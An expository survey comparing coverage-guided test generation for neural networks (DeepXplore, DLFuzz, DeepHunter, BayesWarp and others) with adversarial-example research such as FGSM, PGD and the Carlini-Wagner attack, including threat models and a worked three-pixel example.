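# Test generation for neural networks and adversarial robustness research: how the two compare

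## What are the two research traditions, and where did they come from?

Test generation for neural networks automatically produces new inputs that expose wrong outputs in a trained network. Software engineers have worked on it since 2017 and treat each wrong output as a bug, as they would in an ordinary program. Adversarial robustness research is an older branch of machine learning that studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed so that a model errs although the correct answer stays the same. Both fields start from an existing input that the network usually handles correctly (the seed input), alter it and check the output, but they publish largely in different places. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers from one large part of the testing field, of which 15 appeared at the International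 Conference on Software Engineering and 2 at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Classifiers, loss and gradient

Most of the evidence in both traditions concerns image classifiers. A computer represents an image as a list x of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. A classifier is a function f that maps x to one of k labels, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A neural network computes this function in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer gives a probability for every label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest probability.

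The weights come from training on labelled examples, not from a programmer. The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x when the correct label is y. It is near zero when the network gives y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, and then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it.

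The same calculus works when the weights are held fixed and the pixels are treated as the variables. The gradient ∇ₓJ then shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or darker value would raise the loss. Changing the pixels in those directions produces an image on which the network does worse. Attackers used this method first, and the first coverage-guided test generator used a closely related one.

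### Adversarial examples and the language of security

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to histories of adversarial machine learning that begin with deep networks. They start in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email would get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. Real spammers were doing the same thing. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images, and when filters began extracting that text, the spammers covered the images with noise.

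*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) introduced gradients to attacks on detectors. The attacker has a malicious file and wants a detector to classify it as harmless. The detector flags a file x unless its score g(x) is below zero. The attack lowers g by small gradient steps, and whenever a step goes farther than a set distance d_max from the original file, it moves the result back to that limit. Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot remove any, and found the detectors easy to evade.

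Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at the same phenomenon from a question about smoothness. Researchers had assumed that a tiny change to an image would not change a good network's answer. To check, the group picked a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

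where m is the number of pixel values. An approximate solver found a barely visible r for every network and every sample they tried, and they named the results adversarial examples. Random noise is a poor substitute. On handwritten digits, noise that made the digits hardly readable still left the classifier right 51% of the time, whereas adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to 0%. The errors also carried over between models. Examples made against one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another, on which somewhat larger random noise caused no errors at all.

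An explanation followed a year later. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Take a neuron with n weights of average size m (here a weight, not a pixel count), and shift every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The neuron's sum moves by εmn. With ten times as many inputs the sum moves ten times as far, yet no single pixel has changed by more than ε. The argument suggests a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

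η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Adding η to the image changes each pixel by at most ε. Researchers call the largest change to any single pixel the ℓ∞ distance. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the digit images.

All three groups limited the size of the change, but for different reasons. Biggio and colleagues used the limit to represent the attacker's effort, and Szegedy and colleagues wanted the changed images to look the same to a person. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not react to differences smaller than a camera can record. Later researchers often use one number, ε, without saying which of these it represents.

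The security vocabulary fits this history, since spam filters and malware detectors have real adversaries. It is also useful because accuracy on a test set measures performance on inputs that arrive by chance, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Borrowing from security engineering and cryptography, Biggio and colleagues therefore asked designers to state a threat model, which describes what the adversary wants, knows and can do, before measuring anything. In Biggio and Roli's version, the attacker's goal may be any error or one particular error. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the trained weights (a white-box attack) to only the answers to queries (a black-box attack). The attacker's capability covers whether they can manipulate training data or only test inputs, and which modifications of an input are possible. The modified versions of a seed input that these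 rules allow form its perturbation set. A defence that stops an attacker who can only send queries may fail against one who has the weights, so the claim "this model is robust" has a definite meaning only under a stated threat model. Papernot (2018) drew on older security work, examining the threat models of machine learning through Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for secure computer systems.

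Researchers still define the central term, "adversarial example", in different ways. Goodfellow (2018), who coined it while helping to write the 2013 paper, said in a lecture that the community has no standard definition, and recommended one based on an attacker's intention to cause a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a paper from 2026, instead includes the small size of the change in its definition. The difference matters when a test generator makes a large but harmless-looking change and no attacker is involved.

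### Software testing and the missing oracle

Software testing developed around programs that people write by hand. A tester runs the program on an input and compares the actual output with the expected one. The rule that decides whether an output is wrong is called the oracle. When an output is wrong, a programmer looks for the faulty lines, edits them and runs the tests again. One faulty line (a fault) can produce wrong outputs (failures) on many inputs, so a few repairs may fix a long list of failures.

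Testers rarely have enough inputs, and fuzzing is an easy way to get more. A fuzzer alters existing inputs at random, runs the program on huge numbers of these variants and keeps those that make it crash. But if a program fails on only one 32-bit number, a random guess hits it about once in four billion tries. Many fuzzers therefore track which parts of the code each variant reaches, and favor variants that reached new code when choosing what to alter next.

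That measurement is code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of the outcomes of each "if" that they exercise, and path coverage is the share of whole routes through the program. Engineers also use coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) mentions a standard that requires 100% statement coverage for software at its two critical levels.

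A fuzzer has an easy oracle, because a crash is wrong whatever the input was. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) point out in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* that a neural network does not crash on strange content and will classify any input of the right format. People therefore have to supply the right answers, which is slow and expensive. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) note that even a security professional may have to run a suspicious executable file before deciding whether it is malicious.

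Software engineers already had two ways around this difficulty, which is known as the oracle problem. Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that do the same job and reports any disagreement. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) classes it as a pseudo-oracle, a stand-in for a reference answer that nobody has. Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, if a program p adds two numbers, p(a, b) should equal p(a, 0) + p(b, 0), and the tester can check this without knowing any of the sums. For a classifier, the usual check is that a harmless change to the input should leave the answer the same.

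Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that all the models share, and Szegedy and colleagues showed experimentally that separately trained networks do share mistakes. A metamorphic check raises a false alarm when a change assumed to be harmless alters the correct answer.

### DeepXplore and DeepTest

Pei and colleagues brought these ideas to neural networks in DeepXplore, which they presented at an operating-systems conference in October 2017. They first had to replace code coverage. In most of the systems they examined, a single random input executed 100% of the code, since a network's logic lies in its weights and not in branches. The same input activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. So they counted neurons:

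NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Here N is the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs, out(n, x) the output of neuron n on input x, and t a threshold. In the paper's toy example, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so the neuron coverage is 0.625. (The printed formula has "for all x", but the paper's prose counts every neuron that at least one input activates, as does *RobOT* (2021), a later testing method.) The value depends on the threshold, which varies between papers.

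DeepXplore uses disagreement among three networks trained for the same task as its oracle. It starts from a seed input on which all three agree and changes it by following gradients with respect to the input until one network's answer differs, while also trying to activate neurons that no earlier test has activated. The user specifies which changes count as realistic. The image experiments allowed a uniform shift in brightness, a single rectangle over part of the picture, or several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on a lens. The tool found thousands of disagreements across fifteen networks and five datasets. In one, slightly darkening a road scene changed a steering network's decision from left to right, towards the guardrail.

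DeepTest took the metamorphic route. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built it for networks that steer cars and presented it at a software-engineering conference in 2018. It applies blur, rotation, fog, rain and similar transformations to road images and searches for combinations that raise neuron coverage. Rain should not change the steering angle much, but no single angle is correct either, so the oracle has to allow some slack:

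(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

The left side is the squared gap between the human driver's angle for the original image and the network's angle for the transformed one. MSE_orig is the network's average squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The number of reported violations depends heavily on λ. For simple transformations such as blur and brightness, under one setting of the tool's other filter, DeepTest reported 330 violations at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. Across all transformations and three networks, it reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours at λ = 5, of which 130 were judged to be false alarms after manual inspection. The oracle still relies on human labels for the seed images, so it only removes the need to label new ones.

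### The analogy between programs and models

Both tools rest on an analogy that later papers made explicit. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, drew the two life-cycles one above the other:

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program | Trained model |
| Statement | Neuron |
| Code coverage | Neuron coverage |
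| Failing test case | Misclassified input |
| Bug fixing | Retraining |

Yan and colleagues drew the parallel between code coverage and neuron coverage in order to question it. A test that reaches a new statement makes the program do something it had not done before, but a neuron's output rising just above a threshold may mean nothing of interest, because a network's behaviour changes continuously and may depend on the whole pattern of activity. The value of neuron coverage is therefore an empirical question.

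The last row of the table is equally doubtful. A programmer who fixes a bug edits the lines responsible and can explain why the failure no longer occurs. Retraining means further training on a fixed batch of generated failures, often mixed with the original data. It adjusts weights throughout the network in the hope of removing the fault along with the failures. Tian and colleagues did this with a sample of their fog and rain images. The approach assumes, as *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023) explains, that a failure has many similar failures close to it with the same underlying defect.

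Adversarial researchers had meanwhile developed a repair of their own. In adversarial training the examples do not stay fixed; the trainer makes new ones against the current weights at every step. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form, with a pool of examples that they kept partly refreshing. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the idea into the loss:

J̃(θ, x, y) = α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

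With α = 0.5, the training loss gives equal weight to the original image and to the fast method's estimate of its worst-case neighbour. This training reduced the error rate on fast-gradient examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the rate between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from choosing changes that exploit the model's weaknesses, not just from more varied training images.

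### One research programme or two?

Testing researchers have said from the start that their work differs from research on adversarial examples. Pei and colleagues describe adversarial examples as limited to tiny, invisible changes, because a larger change would need a person to check the label. Tian and colleagues call them one class of erroneous behaviour, and contrast them with their own search for varied failures under conditions that occur on real roads. Duan and colleagues still held this position in 2026. They say that attackers try to succeed within an explicit limit on the change, whereas testers look for unstable decisions, disagreements between models, and varied failures. They add that a changed answer alone shows only that the model is too sensitive, not that it has made an error.

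Other authors see the two traditions as the same activity. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) drops the pursuit of diversity and treats the testing of classifiers as a directed search. It derives projected gradient descent (PGD) from this framework. PGD is the standard attack, which repeats small gradient steps and returns to the perturbation set after each one. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* presents adversarial examples as a striking case of testing done to improve the model. Adversarial robustness researchers have also described their work as testing. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) described accuracy on adversarially changed images as the natural test of robustness. They repeated Dijkstra's warning that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and pointed to fuzzing as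 an encouraging precedent.

In practice, the two traditions are less distinct than either position suggests. Ma and colleagues used four published attacks to produce the test data for their coverage criteria. One of DeepXplore's image changes, the single rectangle, imitates an attacker who blocks part of a camera. For Android malware, DeepXplore may add entries to an app's manifest but not delete any, so that the app keeps working. This closely resembles the add-only rule in the 2013 PDF attack.

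The two views lead to different predictions. If testing is a form of attack, a bug count and an attack success rate measure much the same thing, and a good test generator should do about as well as PGD when both are allowed to make the same changes. If testing is a separate activity, test generators should find failures that gradient attacks miss, and retraining on those failures should help in ways that adversarial training does not.

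## How does each side search for failures?

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, use one condition for the failures that attacks and test generators look for: f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where x is the seed input and δ the change. They call the changed input x′ = x + δ "an adversarial example or a failed test case". The search for such an input also fits a single form:

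choose x′ in S(x) to maximise Obj(x′), and stop when the oracle reports an error

S(x) is the perturbation set, and Obj is the objective, a number that the search tries to raise. A search needs an objective because the oracle returns only yes or no. The oracle gives the same result for an image that almost changes the network's label as for one that comes nowhere near, whereas the loss differs between them. Each method also has a rule for choosing the next x′ to try, such as following a gradient or making random changes.

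### A classifier with three pixels

Take an image with three pixels a, b and c, and a classifier that computes the score

s = 2a − b + c − 0.5

A negative score means the classifier is wrong. The seed (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) scores 1.2 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the classifier gets it right.

The gradient of the score is (2, −1, 1). To lower the score, an attacker darkens a and c and brightens b. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε in this way, the score falls by (2 + 1 + 1)ε = 4ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.15, and any larger limit allows an error. No other change with the same ℓ∞ distance lowers the score as much.

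A tester who may only change the brightness adds the same amount t to all three pixels. The score becomes 0.6 + 2t, because the change in b partly offsets the changes in a and c. It reaches zero only at t = −0.3, twice as far from the seed.

Suppose the tester draws t at random between −0.2 and 0.2. The score never falls below 0.2, so no draw fails. If the range is −0.4 to 0.4, shifts below −0.3 fail. They make up 0.1 of a range 0.8 wide, so one draw in eight fails on average.

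These cases show that a search can find no errors either because none exist or because it stops too soon. Within 0.2, the brightness search's perturbation set contains no errors, so a gradient would not help. Within 0.4, errors exist, and the method only affects how soon the tester finds one. The gradient immediately shows that the image should get darker, while random draws take eight attempts on average.

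Random noise that changes each pixel independently by up to 0.2 produces an error here in only about one draw in 96. It is much less likely to produce one in larger images. In the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of the worst direction grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n. If the weights have equal size, the effect of noise grows only with √n, because random signs mostly cancel. For a digit image of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784 and √n is 28.

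### Gradient attacks

In its common form, the fast gradient sign method uses the loss as its objective and all images within an ℓ∞ distance ε of the seed as its perturbation set. It takes a single step to the edge of that set. For the three-pixel classifier and for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, this step is exactly in the direction that increases the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the seed may be a poor one farther away.

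PGD therefore takes many smaller steps and calculates a new gradient at each:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π maps the image to the nearest point in S(x). For an ℓ∞ limit, Π clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. As Yang and colleagues describe it, PGD usually starts from a small random change inside the set and continues until it finds an error or runs out of time. Because the start is random, it is worth running the attack again from another point.

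*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as a universal "first-order adversary", meaning the strongest attack that uses only local gradient information. The evidence for this is largely experimental. The loss of a deep network can have many separate peaks inside S(x), and PGD may reach only a low one, so an error may exist even when PGD finds none.

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), approached the problem from the other side. PGD fixes the permitted distance and looks for an error, while their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label l. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the formula, here with λ as the weight:

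minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ · g(x′) subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

g(x′) = max(0, maxⱼ≠ₗ Z(x′)ⱼ − Z(x′)ₗ)

Z(x′)ⱼ is the score the network gives label j before converting the scores into probabilities. The term g, called the margin loss, measures how far l's score is below the highest score among the other labels. Once l has the highest score, g is zero and the attack only reduces the distance. An outer search tries different values of λ to find the one that gives the smallest successful change. In the common form, S(x) is now the set of all valid images, and a distance penalty in the objective replaces the distance limit.

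On the three-pixel classifier, this attack would change the pixels by −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. That change has a Euclidean length of 0.245, compared with 0.260 for three equal steps of 0.15. But it moves pixel a by 0.2, which exceeds an ℓ∞ limit of 0.15, so which change is smallest depends on the distance measure.

The attack keeps shrinking the change after it succeeds, so its results usually lie close to the decision boundary, the surface where the label switches. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes this as the default outcome, and a confidence parameter pushes the result further past the boundary. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that the attack is slow because it needs many iterations.

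Black-box attacks use only the network's output scores or final decisions, not its gradients. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* describes these attacks as fairly reliable but slow, and gradient attacks as fast but brittle. Several test generators also use gradients, so gradient use does not distinguish attacks from tests.

### Gradients with a coverage term: DeepXplore and DLFuzz

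Pei and colleagues combined DeepXplore's two aims, disagreement between networks and newly activated neurons, in one objective:

Obj(x′) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x′)[y] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x′)[y] + λ₂ · fₙ(x′)

where Fₖ(x′)[y] is the probability that network k gives to y, the label on which all the networks agreed for the seed. Network j is the one that should change its answer, and fₙ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The algorithm runs as follows:

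1. Take a seed that all the networks label alike, and pick network j at random.
2. Pick an inactive neuron n, and calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to the image.
3. Adjust the gradient so that the step obeys the user's constraint, then take the step.
4. If the networks now disagree, save the image, record which neurons it activated and move to the next seed. Otherwise go back to step 2.

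The tool keeps cycling through the seeds until it reaches the neuron coverage that the user asked for.

Under the brightness constraint, step 3 averages the gradient over all pixels and brightens or darkens the whole image according to the sign of the average. For a search that lowers the three-pixel score, the gradient is (−2, 1, −1) and its average is negative, so the image gets darker until t passes −0.3. DeepXplore corrects the direction before taking a step, whereas PGD takes an unrestricted step and then moves the result back into S(x). PGD also limits the size of the change, while DeepXplore's published algorithm restricts the kind of change and the range of pixel values but sets no limit on the total brightness shift.

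The first sum in the objective, which has no counterpart in PGD, favors images on which the other networks keep their original answer. If they still classify an image as a car, it probably still shows a car, so the term helps to keep the oracle valid as well as to find disagreements. It also steers the search away from images that would fool every network.

Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) removed the need for several networks in *DLFuzz*. Their tool uses a metamorphic check instead, comparing one network's answer on x′ with its own answer on the seed. The objective is

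Obj(x′) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ · Σₙ fₙ(x′)

where p_y is the probability of the seed's original label. The first sum covers the most probable rival labels, four by default, and the last one covers ten selected neurons. With a single rival and λ = 0, only the gap between the runner-up and the original label remains. That is the margin idea of Carlini and Wagner, applied to probabilities and without a chosen target. Guo and colleagues say openly that they borrowed the gradient method from attacks because it is fast, and added the neuron term because attacks leave many neurons inactive. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, accordingly describe DLFuzz as a technique for generating adversarial inputs.

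DLFuzz does its fuzzing by keeping a list of intermediate images. It adds an altered image to the list if the image raises neuron coverage enough and its measured distance from the original stays below 0.02. Each image on the list becomes a new starting point, so a single seed can yield several failures.

Guo and colleagues also tried four ways of selecting neurons to target: those that earlier tests had activated often, those they had activated rarely, those with large weights, and those near the activation threshold. All four raised coverage by similar amounts on the two networks used for the comparison. Since frequently and rarely activated neurons worked about equally well as targets, the search probably does not depend on choosing the right ones.

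### Mutate, check and keep: TensorFuzz and DeepHunter

Other tools use the same loop as ordinary coverage-guided fuzzers and don't calculate gradients. They randomly alter stored inputs, record any failures and store the altered inputs that produce new coverage.

Odena and Goodfellow (2018) built *TensorFuzz* in this way. Goodfellow had introduced the fast gradient sign method four years earlier, so they chose random changes knowing that gradients were an alternative. They looked for, among other failures, numerical errors that make a network output "not a number" instead of a value. They saw no straightforward way to measure how close an ordinary output is to such an error, and so no obvious objective for a gradient-based search. In a digit classifier that they had deliberately built with unsafe arithmetic, the fuzzer found such an error in all ten runs, while random search without coverage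 found none. Their argument is a good one for numerical errors, but it does not apply to misclassification, where the probability of the correct label falls gradually and its gradient can guide the search.

TensorFuzz alters images by adding random noise, and the user can limit the ℓ∞ distance from the original seed. To measure coverage, it records the activations of some layer, often the last or the one before it, as a list of numbers. It stores a new input only if the input's list is more than a distance L from the nearest earlier list. It is more likely to pick recently stored inputs to alter next.

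Suppose that s is the only activation in the three-pixel classifier and that L = 0.1. Starting from a score of 0.6, the fuzzer would store an image that scores 0.45 and another that scores 0.75. It then explores from both, so half of its effort goes towards higher scores, although only lower scores lead towards an error. Still, coverage lets random changes build on one another, so the search can move further than a single random draw.

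TensorFuzz lets the user write any condition as the oracle. In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow looked for digit images on which a network and a copy of it that used less precise arithmetic gave different answers. They allowed an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4. Attackers use the same kind of perturbation set, so only the objective and the oracle differed.

DeepHunter, by Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), draws on eight image transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move the pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). The tool moves the pixels at most once per image, because repeated moves are more likely to make it meaningless. It can change pixel values many times, within this rule:

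- if fewer than α · size(x) pixels have changed, each may change by any amount;
- otherwise, no pixel may change by β · 255 or more.

Here size(x) is the number of pixels, 255 is the largest pixel value, and α and β are fractions that the user sets. The rule allows either a few large changes or many small ones, two perturbation sets that attackers also use. After a rotation or shift, DeepHunter measures later changes against the transformed image, because otherwise even a one-pixel shift would count as a change to almost the whole picture.

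The tool processes images in batches and gives more attempts to those with more room left under the limit. It saves an image as a failure if the network's label has changed, and does not alter that image again. It returns a batch of the remaining images to the pool if the batch increases one of six coverage measures. This decision does not depend on errors, so in the common form the only objective is coverage.

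One of Xie and colleagues' runs shows how much the search depends on this feedback. On one network, guided by simple neuron coverage, DeepHunter stopped gaining coverage after 24 batches. From then on it could only make single changes to images it already had, and it reported no failures. With other coverage measures, it reported thousands of failures on the same network in the same 24 hours.

The obstacle to using gradients to search over rotation and blur is mostly practical. Yang and colleagues class both as non-differentiable changes that gradient methods cannot perform, which is true of the standard attacks because they adjust pixels directly. But blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the strength of the blur. DeepXplore's brightness search already uses the gradient to control a change to the whole image.

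### Searching through a generative model

Random changes to pixels often produce pictures that no camera would take. Some testers therefore search through a generative model, a second network that has learned to produce images like those in a dataset. Its decoder G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. The perturbation set becomes

S(x) = { G(z′) : z′ close to z }

where z is the code of the seed. The brightness search is a tiny case of this, with the decoder G(t) = (0.6 + t, 0.5 + t, 0.4 + t) and one latent number. Real decoders have many more, and their users hope that nearby codes give realistic images with the same correct label.

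*CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) keeps the fuzzing loop but replaces the random transformations with a generator that converts an image into another style and back, producing almost the same picture. The generator learns from the dataset alone, without using the network under test. The tool discards images whose high-level features, as measured by a separate image network, differ too much from the original's. It then uses neuron coverage to choose which of the rest to keep.

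LATTE, the latent-space tool that Duan and colleagues published in June 2026, generates tests by sampling and uses neither coverage nor gradients. It encodes the seed and an "anchor", an image from another class, then moves the seed's code a set distance towards the anchor's. It replaces the result with the nearest entries in a fixed codebook and decodes it into a new image, which the network labels. Each pair of seed and anchor gives one test, and LATTE moves the code only once, with no objective to optimise. The method relies on the idea that a network becomes less certain on the way from one class to another. Duan and colleagues contrast it with an earlier tool, Mimicry, which optimises the latent code over many steps.

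Detect, which Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) describe in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, does use gradients. Its generator has separate numbers for features such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. Detect starts from a random code, not from a dataset image, and calculates how strongly each number affects the network's score:

∂F_y(G(z)) / ∂zᵢ

If the gradient is unavailable, Detect can estimate it by changing each number slightly. It keeps the most influential numbers and moves each in the direction that lowers the network's confidence. Detect then uses a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, to judge whether the altered feature matters for the task. For example, if the task is to detect glasses and changing the eyebrows shifts the score by more than a threshold, Detect reports a failure even when the label stays the same. If the feature matters,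 Detect adjusts the change step by step until it reaches the decision boundary.

Dola and colleagues instead keep the objective of an existing test generator and add the probability that the generative model assigns to the image. Gradient ascent then raises both together, so the search favors plausible images but can still change individual pixels.

### Bayesian search in salient regions: BayesWarp

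*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, June 2026) presents BayesWarp, a tool that changes pixels in only part of the image. It first computes a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the decision. It keeps the top tenth of pixels, draws boxes around connected groups and merges boxes that overlap or lie close together. The boxes it selects may cover up to 60% of the image.

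Searching over every pixel in these boxes would still be slow, so BayesWarp lays a coarse grid over the region. It varies one number per cell and interpolates between cells to get a smooth change. The grid has 16 cells for large photographs, four for small colour images and only one for handwritten digits. With one cell, the tool brightens or darkens the whole region uniformly, apart from occasional random noise.

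Restricting the region can mean that a larger change is needed to cause a failure. In the three-pixel example, pixel a has the largest weight, so it would be the natural choice. But changing a alone brings the score to zero only after a move of 0.3, which is no smaller than the move needed when changing the brightness of the whole image.

For a target label l, the objective is

Obj(x′) = λ · p_l(x′) − (1 − λ) · p_y(x′), with λ = p_l / (p_l + p_y)

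BayesWarp maximises the difference between two probabilities, p_l − p_y, an objective that would suit an attack equally well. Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that first favours weakening the original label and later favours strengthening the target, but λ cancels out because substituting it into the formula gives (p_l² − p_y²) / (p_l + p_y), which equals p_l − p_y.

The search rule is what sets the tool apart. BayesWarp fits a statistical model, a form of Gaussian process, to the changes it has already tried. For any untried grid setting u, the model predicts a value μ(u) of the objective and an uncertainty σ(u). The tool samples 32 possible steps and takes the one with the highest

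μ(u) + κ · σ(u)

where κ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how much it favours unexplored settings. It then runs the network on the result and updates the model. If the objective hardly changes, it adds random noise. Apart from the saliency map, none of this needs gradients.

BayesWarp saves every image whose label differs from the seed's and keeps searching towards the same target label until it has used that label's share of the budget. It then returns to the seed and tries the next most probable label. Duan and colleagues argue that a search that always follows the best direction would keep finding similar failures. Their schedule addresses this, but an attacker could also cover many wrong labels by running Carlini and Wagner's attack once for each.

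### Which parts match

| Method | Use of gradients | What the objective rewards | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | One step | Higher loss | Wrong label |
| PGD | Every step | Higher loss | Wrong label |
| Carlini–Wagner | Every step | Chosen wrong label, small change | Chosen wrong label |
| DeepXplore | Every step | Disagreement, new neurons | Networks disagree |
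| DLFuzz | To choose changes | Rival labels, selected neurons | Label differs from seed's |
| TensorFuzz | None | New activations | Any condition the user sets |
| DeepHunter | None | New coverage | Label differs from seed's |
| LATTE | None | No objective | Label differs from seed's, or two networks disagree |
| Detect | To select features (optional) | Lower confidence | Label changes, or score shifts on an irrelevant feature |
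| BayesWarp | To find salient regions | Target label over original | Label differs from seed's |

The oracles are more similar than they appear in the last column. An attack compares the new label with the correct one, while most single-network test generators compare the new label with the seed's label. The two checks give the same result if the network classified the seed correctly and the change doesn't alter the correct label. DeepXplore and DLFuzz also compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels, which is the central calculation in a gradient attack.

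The perturbation sets differ much more, and the three-pixel example shows that this difference alone can determine whether a search finds a failure. Deciding which changes a test or an attack should allow is a separate question from how to search among them. Methods also differ in what they do after finding a first failure, though not neatly by field. PGD and DeepXplore stop searching from that seed, Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for a smaller change, and DLFuzz and BayesWarp collect more failures from the same seed.

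Coverage is the only part of the search unique to test generators, and not all of them use it. Suppose PGD and DLFuzz had the same perturbation set, oracle and number of steps. Whenever DLFuzz changes pixels to activate a neuron, it moves less directly toward a different label. Coverage should therefore make it find fewer failures, unless activating new neurons helps it find errors that the loss gradient alone would miss.

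## Is test generation an attack under a weaker threat model?

Testers rarely write down a threat model, but every test generator relies on assumptions about the goal, the available knowledge and the permitted changes. Generators also differ in how thoroughly they search. One threat model is weaker than another if an attacker under the stronger model could do everything an attacker under the weaker one can. If test generation had a weaker threat model than adversarial attacks, an attacker could find every failure a tester finds, and a network that withstood every possible attack would pass every generated test.

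Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the same ordering to catch faulty evaluations. Some papers report that a network resists attackers who have its weights better than it resists attackers who can only send queries, which Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. A stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one, so this result means the stronger attack did not search properly, perhaps because it got stuck at a local maximum of the loss.

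| Part | PGD in its usual setting | Test generators | Is testing weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label or a chosen one, often many per seed | No |
| Knowledge | All weights | All weights, some activations, or outputs only | Sometimes |
| Permitted changes | A small change to each pixel | Weather, blur, rotation, generated images, sometimes small pixel changes | Neither contains the other |
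| Search | Worst case, by gradient | Often random sampling, sometimes gradients | Usually |

### One error or many kinds of error

Getting one particular wrong label is harder than getting any wrong label, so a searcher who accepts any error has the easier job. Researchers on both sides do both: PGD and DeepXplore normally accept any error, while Carlini and Wagner's attack and BayesWarp aim for chosen labels. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, are testers who ask for more. In their experiments, the network must prefer a chosen wrong label l by a margin c:

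f_l(x′) − maxⱼ≠ₗ fⱼ(x′) > c

Here fⱼ(x′) is the network's confidence in label j. Carlini and Wagner's attack imposes the same kind of condition when the user raises its confidence parameter.

Testers reply that they want to find more than single errors. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, write that testing aims to cover a network's diverse decision logic in order to expose more of its wrong decisions. To measure this logic, they trace each output back through the layers and keep the neurons that contributed most in each layer. These neurons form a "critical decision path". They then group the paths of the training images into clusters. A new test adds coverage if its path differs from the typical path of its cluster, or if it follows that path with different activation values. The paths matter to the network's decisions, since masking the neurons along them changed the prediction in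 98.9% of cases on average.

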